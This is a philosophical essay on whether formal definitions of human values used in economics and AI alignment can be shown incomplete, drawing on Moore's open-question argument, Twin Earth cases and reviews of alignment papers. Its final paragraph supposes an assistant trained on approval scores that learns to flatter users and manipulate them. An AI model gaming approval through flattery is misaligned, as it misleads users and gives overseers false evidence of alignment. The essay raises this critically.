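# Can a formal definition of human values be shown incomplete?

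## What a formal definition of values is and how it can fall short

A formal definition of human values is an exact rule for working out what a person values, stated without the word "value" or a synonym for it. For example, a rule might say that a person values whatever she chooses when she is free to choose. Anyone who accepts this rule can work out her values from her choices, and can program a computer to do the same. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have proposed such rules, and critics have replied that the rules miss things people care about. People often discover a rule's faults only by using it. The harder question is whether they can establish those faults beforehand, by argument or proof, and whether a single argument could show faults in every rule.

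In this report, the *target* is what people value, before anyone has defined it. A *candidate definition* is an exact rule that somebody offers as an account of the target.

Economists came to want such a rule because they distrusted explanations based on mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they once explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure it accurately. He thought they should use only the order in which a person ranks her options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference without mentioning mental states, by a person's choices, which other people can see.

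AI developers have a more practical reason to want a formal definition of values. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical part, how to encode values or principles so that a machine reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values or principles to encode. A formal definition would answer the normative question in a form that developers could use in the technical part.

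### The basic terms

A *preference* is a person's comparison of two outcomes, such as that she prefers A to B. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 describe the same preferences as 300, 20, 1. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used preferences between gambles to make the size of the gaps between the numbers meaningful too.

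A *reward function* also assigns numbers, but to each step an agent takes, and developers train or build the agent to make the total large. Unlike a utility function, which describes somebody's ranking, a reward function shapes the agent's behaviour and may not match anybody's ranking.

The remaining three terms describe different ways to identify what a person wants. Her *revealed preference* is the ranking that her choices imply. In the simplest version, it ranks X at least as high as Y if she has picked X from a set of options that included Y. Her *approval* is the rating she gives, or would give, to an action or result that someone shows her. Her *idealised preference* is what she would want under improved conditions, which the philosopher Richard Arneson specified as thorough deliberation with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without reasoning errors.

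### One viewer, three answers

Suppose a service picks videos for a user late at night. She clicks on one short clip after another, though she could pick a documentary or close the app. When she does watch a documentary, she gives it a thumbs-up, which she hardly ever does for a clip. When she is asked to think about it, she says she would rather be asleep.

If what she values is what she chooses, the service should play another clip. If it is what she approves of, the service should play a documentary. If it is what she would want on reflection, the service should stop. The service has to do one thing next, and each rule leads to a different action, even if she values all three in different respects, as most people probably do.

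The example is a little simplified, but it is not far-fetched. By its own account, YouTube first relied on clicks, then learned in 2011 that people click on videos they do not go on to watch. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also imperfect. The writer of the account recalls staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube then began asking viewers for star ratings, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since most people do not fill in surveys, a trained model predicts the ratings they would have given.

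Research on news and video feeds finds similar gaps. *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, a 2026 audit of news recommenders, compared the interests that 698 readers stated with the articles they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but shuffling the stated interests among readers still gave 62%. So stated interests help predict clicks, but not by much. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a test that measures a person's preferences in two ways. She scrolls through eight posts for a minute, then divides ten coins among the kinds of content she wants to see. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none.

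Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, also distinguish what users state on demand from what they come to want after considering their goals. They built a browser extension for YouTube's short videos that prompts such reflection and adjusts the feed to match. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, 49% of the videos in the prompted group's feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20% in a group that had to set and apply preferences unprompted. The trial is tiny, but it suggests that the choice of rule can change a good part of what a person sees.

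None of this settles which rule is right. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a viewer as two decision-makers: an impulsive one, who moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals, and a forward-looking one, who gets to decide only when it does not. Without the impulsive one, longer sessions would mean a happier user, but with both, a longer session can mean either more satisfaction or less control. The model defines happiness by the preferences of the forward-looking self, which the three researchers treat as the person's actual preferences. That is a reasonable modelling decision, but a defender of revealed preference would dispute it.

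### Definitions, measures and proxies

A thumbs-up can be used in three ways. Someone might use it as a *definition*, so that what the viewer values is whatever she gives a thumbs-up, and nothing else. Someone might instead use it as a *measure*, treating it as evidence about what she values and weighing it alongside other evidence. Or the service might use it as a *proxy*, and try to collect as many thumbs-up as possible because it can neither write down nor measure the target itself.

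The difference is clear when her thumb slips and she accidentally rates a video she dislikes. Under the definition, she values that video. Someone measuring her values would treat the slip as noise. The slip hardly matters to the service, unless the system learns to place the button where people are likely to press it by accident.

An objection that refutes a definition may not count against a measure or a proxy, and critics do not always check which one they are attacking. Samuelson offered a definition, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not adopt it. Some still hold that preferences are just patterns of choice. Others treat preferences as states of mind and choices as evidence of them, and pointing out that people sometimes choose badly does not refute that view. YouTube also used watch time as a measure. If the company had defined value as watch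 time, its worry that viewers regret some of that time would have made no sense.

It is also easy to make a definition irrefutable by stipulating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates *stipulative* definitions, which assign a meaning and need not fit earlier usage, from *descriptive* ones, which must fit it. If a developer stipulates that "value" means "number of clicks", she cannot be wrong, but her definition gives no information about the human values she set out to define.

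### What alignment researchers mean by values

AI researchers call the task of making systems act in line with human values *value alignment*. In an early paper on what this might mean, Gabriel lists six things an AI system could be aligned with.

| Alignment with | The agent does | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
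| Expressed intentions | what I mean it to do | I may intend something misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour shows I prefer | People choose things that harm them, wish others ill, and want less when they have learned to expect less |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to harm herself or others |
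| Interest or well-being | what is best for me, objectively speaking | It leaves open whose interests count and how to trade them off |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | Someone has to pick the principles, and reasonable people disagree |

Not all six are strictly candidate definitions. "What it morally ought to do" only restates the target, and so does "what is best for me" until somebody lists what is good for a person. Gabriel does not claim otherwise, and argues for finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse rather than searching for the true moral theory. The table has no separate row for approval, although asking people to rate outputs soon became a standard way to train chatbots.

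Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how researchers treat values in practice. They started from four much-cited papers on training models with human feedback and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, dropped papers that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators from the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, including whether it defines or describes value, whether it treats values as measurable, and whether it names the people whose values it means. They also recorded whether it treats values as preferences revealed by behaviour or as principles, and as fixed or changing. Each question allowed two answers, plus "not applicable".

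Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Yet 90% treat values as measurable, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them (9% use principles), and 87% rely on some form of utility maximisation. About 91% do not identify a particular group whose values the system should follow, and 53% treat values as static.

The sample behind these figures started from four papers on human feedback and stops at 2024. A search from that starting point will find a literature full of preferences and reward maximisation, which is why Smart and colleagues themselves call the utility figure unsurprising. Agreement between annotators was also uneven. The paper reports around 85% overall, but the rates it lists question by question average about 70%. On whether a paper defines value, the question behind the headline figure, annotators agreed 75% of the time, with a kappa of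 0.22. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It also runs low when most answers fall on one side, as they did here, so 0.22 is not as bad as it looks. Still, 79% is best read as "a large majority". The 53% is less reliable, because annotators agreed only about half the time on that question.

A review with a different sample reached a similar conclusion. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) searched a general database of computer science papers up to November 2023 and analysed 172. It judged the definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow", and found authors using values, goals and preferences interchangeably. Only one person coded the papers, so there is no agreement rate to check. The selection rules favoured papers that at least try to define value alignment, which if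 anything should have made the field's definitions look better than they are.

A paper that doesn't define human values can't contain a false definition of them, and some papers say outright that they don't offer one. The 2022 paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Smart and colleagues quote and use as one of their four starting points, says that its procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its own labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. Proof that labellers' ratings differ from human values would therefore not refute that paper. It would weaken the assumption, which Li (2026) describes as common in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, that a machine aligned with people's preferences is thereby aligned with their values. Anyone who assumes this needs preferences and values to coincide at least roughly, even if they never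 write down a definition.

### Four failures

To call a definition "incomplete" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

A formal definition may give the *wrong verdict* on some case. Revealed preference ranks another clip above sleep for the viewer, and most people would call that a mistake. But calling it a mistake requires knowing something about what she values independently of the definition, and a determined defender can always reply that she really did value the clip more, whatever she said afterwards.

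A definition may give *no verdict*. If approval means the ratings she has actually given, the definition gives no verdict on sleep, because the service has never let her rate it. Adding the ratings she *would* give fills the gap, but nobody can observe those. Revealed preference has gaps too. Gabriel points out that behaviour is a reliable guide only to choices people actually face, which leaves out rare but important ones such as emergencies. However, a missing verdict is a fault only where the target has an answer. The Stanford entry on preferences mentions a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. If there is no fact about which she prefers, a definition that ranked them would be wrong.

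A formal definition may yield *several incompatible verdicts*. The viewer's clicks fit the theory that she loves clips equally as well as the theory that she wants to sleep but keeps giving in to impulse. A reward function that gives every step the same number fits any behaviour. Theorems on learning from behaviour make the general problem precise.

A definition's *form* may also be unable to express the target at all. A simple utility function exists only if the person can compare every pair of options and her preferences never run in a circle. If she truly cannot rank the pyramids and the panda, even as equals, no assignment of numbers is right, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Better data would not help, because the problem is using a single scale.

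None of this is incompleteness in Kurt Gödel's sense, which concerns statements that a formal system can neither prove nor refute.

### Three standards of success

How serious a failure is depends on what the definition was supposed to achieve. The strictest standard is *same meaning*, under which the defining phrase must mean the same thing as "what she values". The open-question argument is a test of this, based on whether someone who understands all the words could still sensibly doubt the definition.

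A weaker requirement than sameness of meaning is that a definition give the right verdict in every *possible* case. The Stanford entry on definitions illustrates the difference with "water is H2O". On a widely held view, nothing could be water without being H2O, so the definition has no possible counterexample, yet "water" and "H2O" plainly differ in sense. A definition of values might likewise fail the same-meaning test and still never give a wrong answer. Agreement in all *actual* cases is a still weaker requirement. "George Washington" and "the first President of the United States" refer to the same person, but somebody else could have been the first President.

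Engineers may instead ask that the definition be *close enough to optimise safely*. Philosophers have a precedent for judging definitions by use. Rudolf Carnap called it *explication*, which means keeping the uses of a term that matter and dropping the rest. For example, mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This has odd consequences that no one meant by "pair", but mathematicians accept them because two pairs are still equal exactly when their members match in order.

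With values, it is much less clear which mismatches are harmless. A definition with many small errors may do little damage in a service that only reorders a list of ten videos, while one with a few errors can do a lot if a powerful system exploits them. Gabriel warns that even where an objective is almost right, its optimum could be disastrous. Agreement on past cases is poor protection, because an optimiser produces new ones. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who can bioengineer potato chips to maximise how many the guests eat. A rule that was right about every existing chip could still be wrong about the new ones.

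## The open-question argument

The best-known argument against defining value requires a definition to meet the strictest standard, having the same meaning as the term it defines. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore published it in *Principia Ethica* in 1903. He thought anyone could refute a definition of "good" by considering one question about it, without finding a case that the definition gets wrong.

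The definition Moore tests at most length is that "good" means "what we desire to desire". To desire to desire something is to wish that one wanted it, as the late-night viewer may wish she wanted sleep instead of another clip. This is close to approval, since it picks out the wants a person endorses when she considers them. Moore doesn't say who held this view. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, traces it to Bertrand Russell, who proposed it in 1897 to the Apostles, a secret Cambridge discussion society. Russell concluded that ethics is a branch of psychology, since on this definition we only have to learn what we desire to desire in order to learn what is good.

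Moore replies that if the definition is right, we can replace "good" with "what we desire to desire" wherever it occurs. So "Is it good to desire to desire sleep?" should mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire sleep?" But Moore says that people who ask the first question do not have "anything so complicated" in mind, and that they understand perfectly well what it would mean to doubt that the answer is yes. He concludes that "good" and "what we desire to desire" express different notions.

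Pigden sets the argument out in steps. Applied to Russell's definition, it goes like this:

1. Someone who understands all the words can still sensibly ask, "Is what we desire to desire good?"
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see on reflection that they do.
3. So "good" does not mean "what we desire to desire". (Otherwise the question would be as silly as "Are bachelors unmarried?")
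4. The meaning of a word like "good" is the property it stands for, so words with different meanings stand for different properties.
5. So goodness is not the property of being what we desire to desire.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the rest, so only 1, 2 and 4 need testing. Moore also claims that the argument works against every other definition of "good" in terms of nature, psychology or the supernatural. His support for this is thin. Sinclair (2019) observes in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics* that Moore generalises from examples. Moore invites readers to try the experiment on each definition in turn and is confident of the result.

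*Principia Ethica* also contains an older argument, which Moore took from Henry Sidgwick and which people often confuse with the open-question argument. Suppose someone says that we should promote whatever is more evolved because it is better, and then explains that "better" just means "more evolved". Her reason amounts to "the more evolved is more evolved", which is no reason to do anything. Derek Parfit later made a related objection about triviality. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, thinks that Moore's attack exposes an inconsistency in some of his opponents but does not refute the view that goodness is a natural property. Pigden agrees about this older argument, and adds that it does not apply to Russell's definition. Russell defined the good as what we desire to desire in order to explain why people who think something good are moved to pursue it, not to urge anyone to maximise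 it. Only the open-question argument threatens a definition with that purpose.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

In 1939 William Frankena objected that Moore's attack on definitions of "good" begs the question. Whether it does depends on what makes a question "open". Vessel's *Moore's Open Question Maneuvering* collects several ways philosophers have used the word. In one sense, a question is open if the meanings of its words do not settle the answer. In that sense, step 1 simply asserts that "good" does not mean "what we desire to desire". Russell would deny that, and Moore has given him no reason to change his mind.

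Looser readings avoid this. David Lewis, for example, counted a question as open if it makes sense as an expression of genuine doubt in a serious discussion. Russell could admit that people express such doubts without giving up his definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* builds a better argument from this admission. It assumes only that the question *seems* open to people who know how to use the words, and infers that it really is open because that is the simplest explanation of why it seems so.

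I think the repaired argument answers Frankena, but it gives Moore evidence rather than the proof he wanted. It is an inference to the best explanation, so it succeeds only if the rival explanations are worse, and his opponents can offer several. Perhaps competent speakers do not always know what their words mean in the relevant sense. Perhaps "good" does not describe anything, so no description could match it.

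### The paradox of analysis

The assumption that synonyms are obvious on reflection (step 2) caused problems for Moore's other work, much of which consisted of analysing concepts. On the traditional picture, analysing a concept means breaking it into simpler parts. Laskowski and Finlay give the example of defining "pious" as "approved by the gods", which would make the concept of piety a compound of the concepts of approval and gods.

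If an analysis is correct, the two phrases mean the same thing. By step 2, every competent speaker can already see this, so the analysis teaches her nothing. If the analysis does teach her something, the sameness of meaning was not obvious to her, so by step 2 the phrases differ in meaning and the analysis is false. Every analysis is therefore either trivial or wrong. Philosophers call this the *paradox of analysis*. C. H. Langford published it in 1942, though Pigden thinks Moore probably discovered it himself.

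The natural reply is to reject step 2. A child can use the word "circle" correctly for years before learning that a circle is the set of points in a plane at a fixed distance from a centre. She may sensibly ask whether this definition is correct, even though it is. The Stanford entry makes a similar point about grammar. Native speakers follow rules that they might not recognise if a linguist wrote them down, so "It breaks this rule, but is it ungrammatical?" can seem an open question to people who follow the rule every day.

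If some truths about meaning are unobvious, Russell's definition could still be correct, and in 1989 David Lewis revived a version of it. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* he held, roughly, that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it. Lewis offered this as an analytic truth. According to someone in the audience, he said he was the person Moore had warned them against.

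Pigden thinks part of Moore's argument survives. He replaces step 2 with a weaker principle: if some competent speakers find it evident that two expressions differ in meaning, that is evidence that they do. Somebody must now be able to conceive of a thing that fits the definition but is not good, or is good but does not fit the definition. Merely failing to see a connection is no longer enough. Lewis replied that it is easy to say that people are depraved, and asked what exactly *ideal* people would be disposed to value that is bad, or fail to value that is good.

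Pigden answers with a science-fiction example in which humans spread through the galaxy and ruin every planet they reach. He argues that it is at least conceivable that human extinction would then be good from the point of view of the universe, but that even ideal humans would surely not come to desire to desire it, because wanting our species to survive is part of our make-up. I find the claim about extinction more convincing than the claim about desire. Lewis could reply that conditions ideal enough to remove other biases would weaken this one too. Still, the example shows that the revised argument needs a separate case against each definition. Pigden accepts this, and says that even a successful case discredits a definition without conclusively refuting it.

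### Jackson's long definition

Frank Jackson emphasises unobviousness more than Lewis does. In his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, he proposes that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays the "rightness role" in mature folk morality. Mature folk morality is what ordinary moral opinion would become after debate and critical reflection, and the rightness role is the place that rightness has in it. For Jackson, the connection between rightness and the role is a matter of meaning, but we have to find out which property fills the role. So "This act maximises happiness, but is it right?" is open now because nobody has finished finding out which property that is. He also argues that a rich enough non-moral description of a situation entails what is right in it, but that the entailment is too complicated to see at a glance.

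Someone might still ask, after the debate is over and the role is filled, whether the thing that fills it is right. Jackson says his side may then "dig in [its] heels". He thinks any remaining doubt is left over from an old view that the word "right" is somehow attached to a Platonic form.

Nuccetelli and Seay, in *Does Analytical Moral Naturalism Rest on a Mistake?*, reply that this begs the question against everyone who has the doubt. Their own version of Moore's argument asks each reader to compare what she means by "right" with what she means by "pleasure-maximising". They argue that because people ordinarily know the contents of their own thoughts without inference or experiment, her judgement that the two differ deserves trust until someone gives her a reason to distrust it. They would repeat the comparison for a representative range of plausible definitions and conclude that it is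 reasonable to doubt them all. They concede that correct definitions can be unobvious and that such judgements are sometimes mistaken, but they aim to put the burden of proof on Jackson.

This is a fair complaint about stubbornness, but I am less sure that self-knowledge can support the rest of the argument. The child who compares "circle" with "set of points at a fixed distance from a centre" will probably judge that she means different things by them, and she will be wrong. Introspection is most trustworthy when both phrases are short and familiar. Jackson's definition refers to a whole body of moral opinion in a form it has not yet taken, and nobody can hold that in mind to compare it with anything. This protects the definition from objections based on introspection, but as long as nobody can write down mature folk morality, nobody can use the definition to work out a verdict, and it cannot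 help someone who needs an exact rule.

### Water and H2O

So far the dispute has been about words, but Moore cared more about goodness itself. To get from the word to the property, he relied on step 4. That step assumes that words with different meanings refer to different properties, which an ordinary example refutes.

Suppose someone understands both "water" and "H2O", but learned the first at home and the second from a chemistry book that never connected the two. A chemist tells her that the liquid in a glass is H2O, and she asks, "But is it water?" Her question is sensible, so Moore's reasoning correctly concludes that "water" does not mean "H2O". Step 4 then implies that being water and being H2O are different properties, but water is H2O. The reasoning is valid and the error does not come from its other premises, so step 4 must be false.

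In 1892, Gottlob Frege distinguished the *sense* of an expression, which is roughly the way it presents something, from its *reference*, the thing it presents. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense but refer to the same planet, which astronomers had to discover. Moore needed this distinction in *Principia Ethica* but didn't have it. As Sinclair explains, he took the meaning of a word to be the object it stands for, so two different meanings had to be two different objects. Pigden credits Bob Durrant with first pointing out, in 1970, how much Moore's conclusion depends on this assumption.

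Without step 4, someone can agree that "good" has no synonym in the language of science or psychology and still hold that goodness is a natural property. Richard Boyd and others defended this view in the 1980s with an account of how words come to refer to things. People used "water" for the stuff in rivers and wells long before they knew any chemistry. On this account, the word referred to H2O all along, because H2O caused them to use it as they did. "Good" might likewise refer to whatever property regulates our use of it, even if none of us could say which property that is.

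The water example shows only that goodness could be identical to a natural property. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, and anyone who says that goodness is some natural property needs evidence too.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked the comparison with water in a series of papers that began in the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", is a different compound, XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local replies "No, water is XYZ", they aren't really disagreeing. They are using the same sound for two substances, and the argument ends once they find this out.

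People on *Moral* Twin Earth use "good" and "right" much as we do. They use the words to praise and blame, and give them great weight when deciding what to do. But suppose a property to do with the consequences of actions regulates our use of "right", while a property to do with following certain duties regulates theirs, perhaps because they are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy. One of us says it is right to break a promise to save several lives, and one of them says it isn't.

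If "right" worked like "water", it would refer to a different property on each planet, so the two speakers would be talking past each other and both could be correct. Horgan and Timmons expect readers to think that the speakers really disagree about what is right. If so, speakers on both planets mean the same thing by "right", even though different properties regulate their use of the word, and the account that worked for "water" fails for moral words. The case has worried even philosophers who reject its conclusion. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014), for example, describes it as a serious but mistaken challenge.

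In 2016, Janice Dowell objected to using readers' judgments about Moral Twin Earth as evidence. English speakers have some authority about English words because they have learned the conventions for using them, but they have no such authority about an imaginary community's language. Yet readers have to judge whether our word "right" correctly translates the Moral Twin Earth word "right", and their competence in English doesn't equip them to do that. Dowell argues that Putnam's case is less vulnerable to this objection because it can be put as a question about what our own word "water" applies to.

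I think Dowell is right that the intuition is weaker evidence than it feels, but it may not be the only evidence. Even among English speakers, people who judge actions by their consequences argue with people who judge them by duties, and they take themselves to disagree. Boyd could answer that a single property regulates the word for the whole community and that one side is wrong about it. So this case doesn't refute him, but it does suggest that we are reluctant to treat a difference in standards as a difference in meaning.

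Eric Gampel reached a similar conclusion in 1997 without imagining another planet. People who say "water" are ready to be corrected by whatever chemists find in samples of it. In the passage that Vessel quotes, Gampel argues that we use "good" differently, because we treat our ordinary standards for evaluating things as decisive and don't intend to defer to a science of the things we have called good. David Brink replied in 2001 that we may instead defer to the natural properties that moral reasoning would eventually pick out. His reply would save the view that goodness is a natural property, but it would weaken the analogy between "good" and "water".

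### Why the question stays open

If "right" means the same on both planets, the most likely explanation is that people on both use the word to settle how to act. Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton had already used this idea in 1992 to restate Moore's argument. On their reading, as Sinclair reports, a question is open if we can easily imagine what it would be like to dispute the answer. They suggest that questions about "good" stay open because the word is linked to guiding action in a way that descriptions are not. For any natural property, we seem able to imagine clear-headed people who agree that an act has it but don't see that as a reason or motive to do it. It is harder to imagine someone who sincerely judges that an act is good but thinks this has no bearing on what to do.

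McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, says that the most influential defences of Moore's argument now rely on how hard it is to explain what ethical concepts do in deliberation if ethical properties are natural.

Non-cognitivists, such as A. J. Ayer, can easily explain the open question without accepting Moore's own view. They hold that calling something good expresses an attitude and does not describe the thing, so I can grant that something is pleasant without having decided whether to approve of it. On their view, "good" has no descriptive synonym, but there is no special property of goodness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that non-cognitivists benefited at least as much from Moore's argument as his own side did.

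The link between moral judgement and action is also disputed, because some people seem to make sound moral judgements and not care. Michael Smith therefore proposes a weaker link, on which a person who judges an act right will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. Even if some such link exists, it counts more heavily against some definitions than others. "More evolved" has no obvious connection with anybody's motives. Russell and Lewis, however, offered their definition precisely to supply such a connection, since people who desire what they desire to desire will be moved by what is good under that definition. But the definition refers to what "we" desire to desire, and someone whose second-order desires differ from everyone else's can accept that "we" desire to desire a thing without being motivated by it.

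Sinclair notes that defenders of this version claim only a presumption against defining "good". Our sense that the question is open may come from attachment to a mistaken idea of what ethical words mean. I think the presumption is reasonable, but it rests on something particular to words like "good", which matters when the argument is applied to definitions of other things.

### From "good" to "what she values"

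Moore asked what is good, whereas an alignment definition is usually meant to capture what a particular person values, which is a question about her psychology. If she values revenge, I can report that accurately without thinking that revenge is good. Some early definitions treated the two questions as one. Ralph Barton Perry, whom Nuccetelli and Seay cite, held in 1926 that "x is valuable" means "interest is taken in x". Moore's argument is a good challenge to Perry, because we can agree that people take an interest in revenge and still ask whether revenge is valuable. It is not an objection to someone who only wants to know what people take an interest in.

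The test can still be applied to psychological words, and Moore thought so too. He imagines someone defining pleasure as the sensation of red, and says we would be entitled to laugh at him.

On the first definition, to value something is to choose it. When the viewer clicks on another clip, "She chose it, but does she value it?" is a sensible question, because she might have clicked out of habit or boredom. By contrast, "She chose it, but did she pick it?" hardly makes sense as a question. A defender of revealed preference can refine the definition and say that she values what she would choose every time, from any set of options, knowing exactly what was on offer. It still makes sense to ask whether she values what she would choose under those conditions, and people do ask this about smoking, often their own.

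Approval is less clear-cut. If approving means pressing the thumbs-up button, "She approved it, but does she value it?" is clearly an open question, because she may have pressed it to be kind to a friend who made the film. If approving means sincere, considered endorsement, the question sounds odder, but that may be because "endorse" has come to mean something like "judge to be valuable", which would make the definition circular. If the definition instead specifies in neutral terms which response counts as approval, to which question and in what state of mind, one can again doubt whether she values what she approved.

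So both questions are open, but the explanation that Darwall, Gibbard and Railton give for "good" doesn't carry over to them. "She values sleep" describes her, and I can accept it without having any motive to help her sleep. If value words resist definition because they guide the speaker's action, that is no reason to expect "what she values" to resist it. The explanation has more force when she asks the question about herself, since her answer may be partly a decision about how to live. It applies in full to another question developers face, which is whether the system should give her what she values. Even a completely accurate definition of her values leaves that question open, because it is about what to do.

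The comparison with water also looks better when the target is psychological. Suppose people on another planet used "values" for whatever a person reliably chooses, and we used it for what she endorses. I am inclined to say that we would be talking about two different states of mind and would have no deep disagreement. We are also used to psychologists discovering surprising things about the mind. Someone could therefore admit that "She chose it, but does she value it?" is an open question, and still propose as a discovery that valuing something *is* a disposition to choose it under certain conditions. That proposal may be false, but the fact that the question is open doesn't show that it is.

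Moore's argument uses only the fact that the question makes sense, which isn't enough to show that a definition is incomplete. "It's H2O, but is it water?" makes sense too, and the answer is always yes. In the viewer's case the answer seems obviously to be no, but then the objection comes from that answer and whatever reasons we have for giving it.

The open question therefore shows at most that choice and approval are not *obvious* synonyms for what she values. It doesn't show whether either applies to exactly the same cases as what she values. In his own example, Moore allowed that what we desire to desire might always be good, and even that everything good might be something we desire to desire, although he thought it very doubtful. He also hoped to find a true general account of which things are good, and he insisted that the word "good" was indefinable partly to reduce the risk of error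 in that search.

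## Truths by definition and substantive truths

Moore worried that people would mistake a true generalisation about good things for a definition of "good". "Bachelors are unmarried" is an *analytic truth*, meaning that it is true because of what its words mean, so we can know it without studying any bachelors. "Bachelors sleep badly", if true, is a *substantive truth*, because the meaning of "bachelor" doesn't settle how well bachelors sleep. "Values are what people approve of" could be either, and people who say such things don't always make clear which they intend. It is tempting to treat one sentence as both, because a truth by definition is safe from counterexamples and a substantive truth is worth knowing.

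### Four uses of one sentence

A developer who writes "values are what people approve of" at the top of a design document may only be announcing how she will use the word "values". No fact about people can refute a stipulation like this, but it can still go wrong. The defined term may refer to nothing. Luke Muehlhauser's *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of somebody who says that by "sound" he means messenger fairies flying through the ether. "What people approve of" would also refer to nothing if it meant what *all* people approve of and there were nothing they all approved of. A more common problem is that the developer or her readers slip back into the ordinary sense of "values" halfway through the document.

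She may instead be reporting what "values" already means in English, in which case the evidence is how competent speakers use the word. If they describe people as approving of things they don't value, and nobody hears a contradiction, that counts against the report. The definition may also leave out something that ordinary talk assumes. Lillehammer argues in *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* that everyday ethical talk assumes a normative reality that does not depend on anyone's responses. If he is right, a definition in terms of responses might still describe everything there is, but it would not be what people mean.

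A third possibility is that she wants to reform the word, as the International Astronomical Union did with "planet" in 2006. Richard Brandt and John Rawls offered *reforming definitions* of ethical words in the 1970s, and Peter Railton has used the method too. Tanyi (2006), in *Naturalism and Triviality*, describes such definitions as substitutes for a word's actual use, so it is no objection that speakers currently mean something else. A better objection is that people can't use the redefined word for what they used the old one for. Tanyi reports that Railton sets two conditions for revising an ethical term: the revision must keep the term's central functions, and its author must show why we should deliberate and act by the property it picks out. People use "values" to criticise their own approval, as in "I gave it five stars, but it isn't what I care about". A reform that leaves them no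 way to say this probably fails the first condition. Lillehammer, in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, despairs of finding any satisfactory account of reasons for action that does without a response-independent reality.

Finally, she may think that somebody has discovered what values are, as chemists discovered what water is. On this reading, the words differ in meaning but refer to the same thing, and one possible case of valuing without approving would refute her. The absence of such cases would not prove her right. Animals with hearts and animals with kidneys are nearly *coextensive*, meaning that the two descriptions apply to the same cases, but having a heart is not the same as having a kidney. She also needs to explain why valuing and approving always go together.

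Suppose the late-night viewer gives a documentary a thumbs-up out of guilt and doesn't care about it at all. If the sentence is used in the first way, she values the documentary in the developer's sense, and her indifference is no objection. If it is used in the second way, the developer has to show that English speakers would call this valuing. Someone reforming the word can accept an odd result in exchange for a tidier definition. But if the sentence was meant as a discovery, the case refutes it, and replying "that's just how I use the word" gives up the claim to have discovered something.

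### The substitution test

We can see what meaning is lost when we adopt a definition by substituting it for the word it defines in sentences people already use. If "valued" means "approved", then "people approve of what they value" becomes "people approve of what they approve of". The original is a claim that psychologists could investigate, and it may sometimes be false, since a person can value money or status and disapprove of herself for it. The new sentence is true by definition. Similarly, "he values status but doesn't approve of it" could ordinarily describe a real person, but under this definition it is a contradiction.

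When substituting a definition makes a seemingly informative sentence empty, the test does not settle whether the sentence was empty all along or the definition changed what it was about. Someone like Jackson, who thinks truths about meaning can be hard to see, may say the sentence only seemed informative. The test also cannot refute discovered identities. Replacing "H2O" with "water" turns "water is H2O" into "water is water", but chemists still discovered that water is H2O.

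Substituting the definition into a claim is very useful, however, when the definition is a stipulation. Suppose a company trains an assistant to maximise a score that predicts users' approval. It defines "aligned" as "gets a high score" and announces that training has made the assistant more aligned. Substituting the definition turns this into the claim that training to raise the score has raised the score. The claim is not quite a tautology, because training can fail, and a score that stays high on new questions is a real engineering result. But it is no evidence that the assistant does what users value. If the assistant has learned to flatter people and they rate flattery highly, it is aligned by definition, and a user's complaint of manipulation does not count against its alignment.

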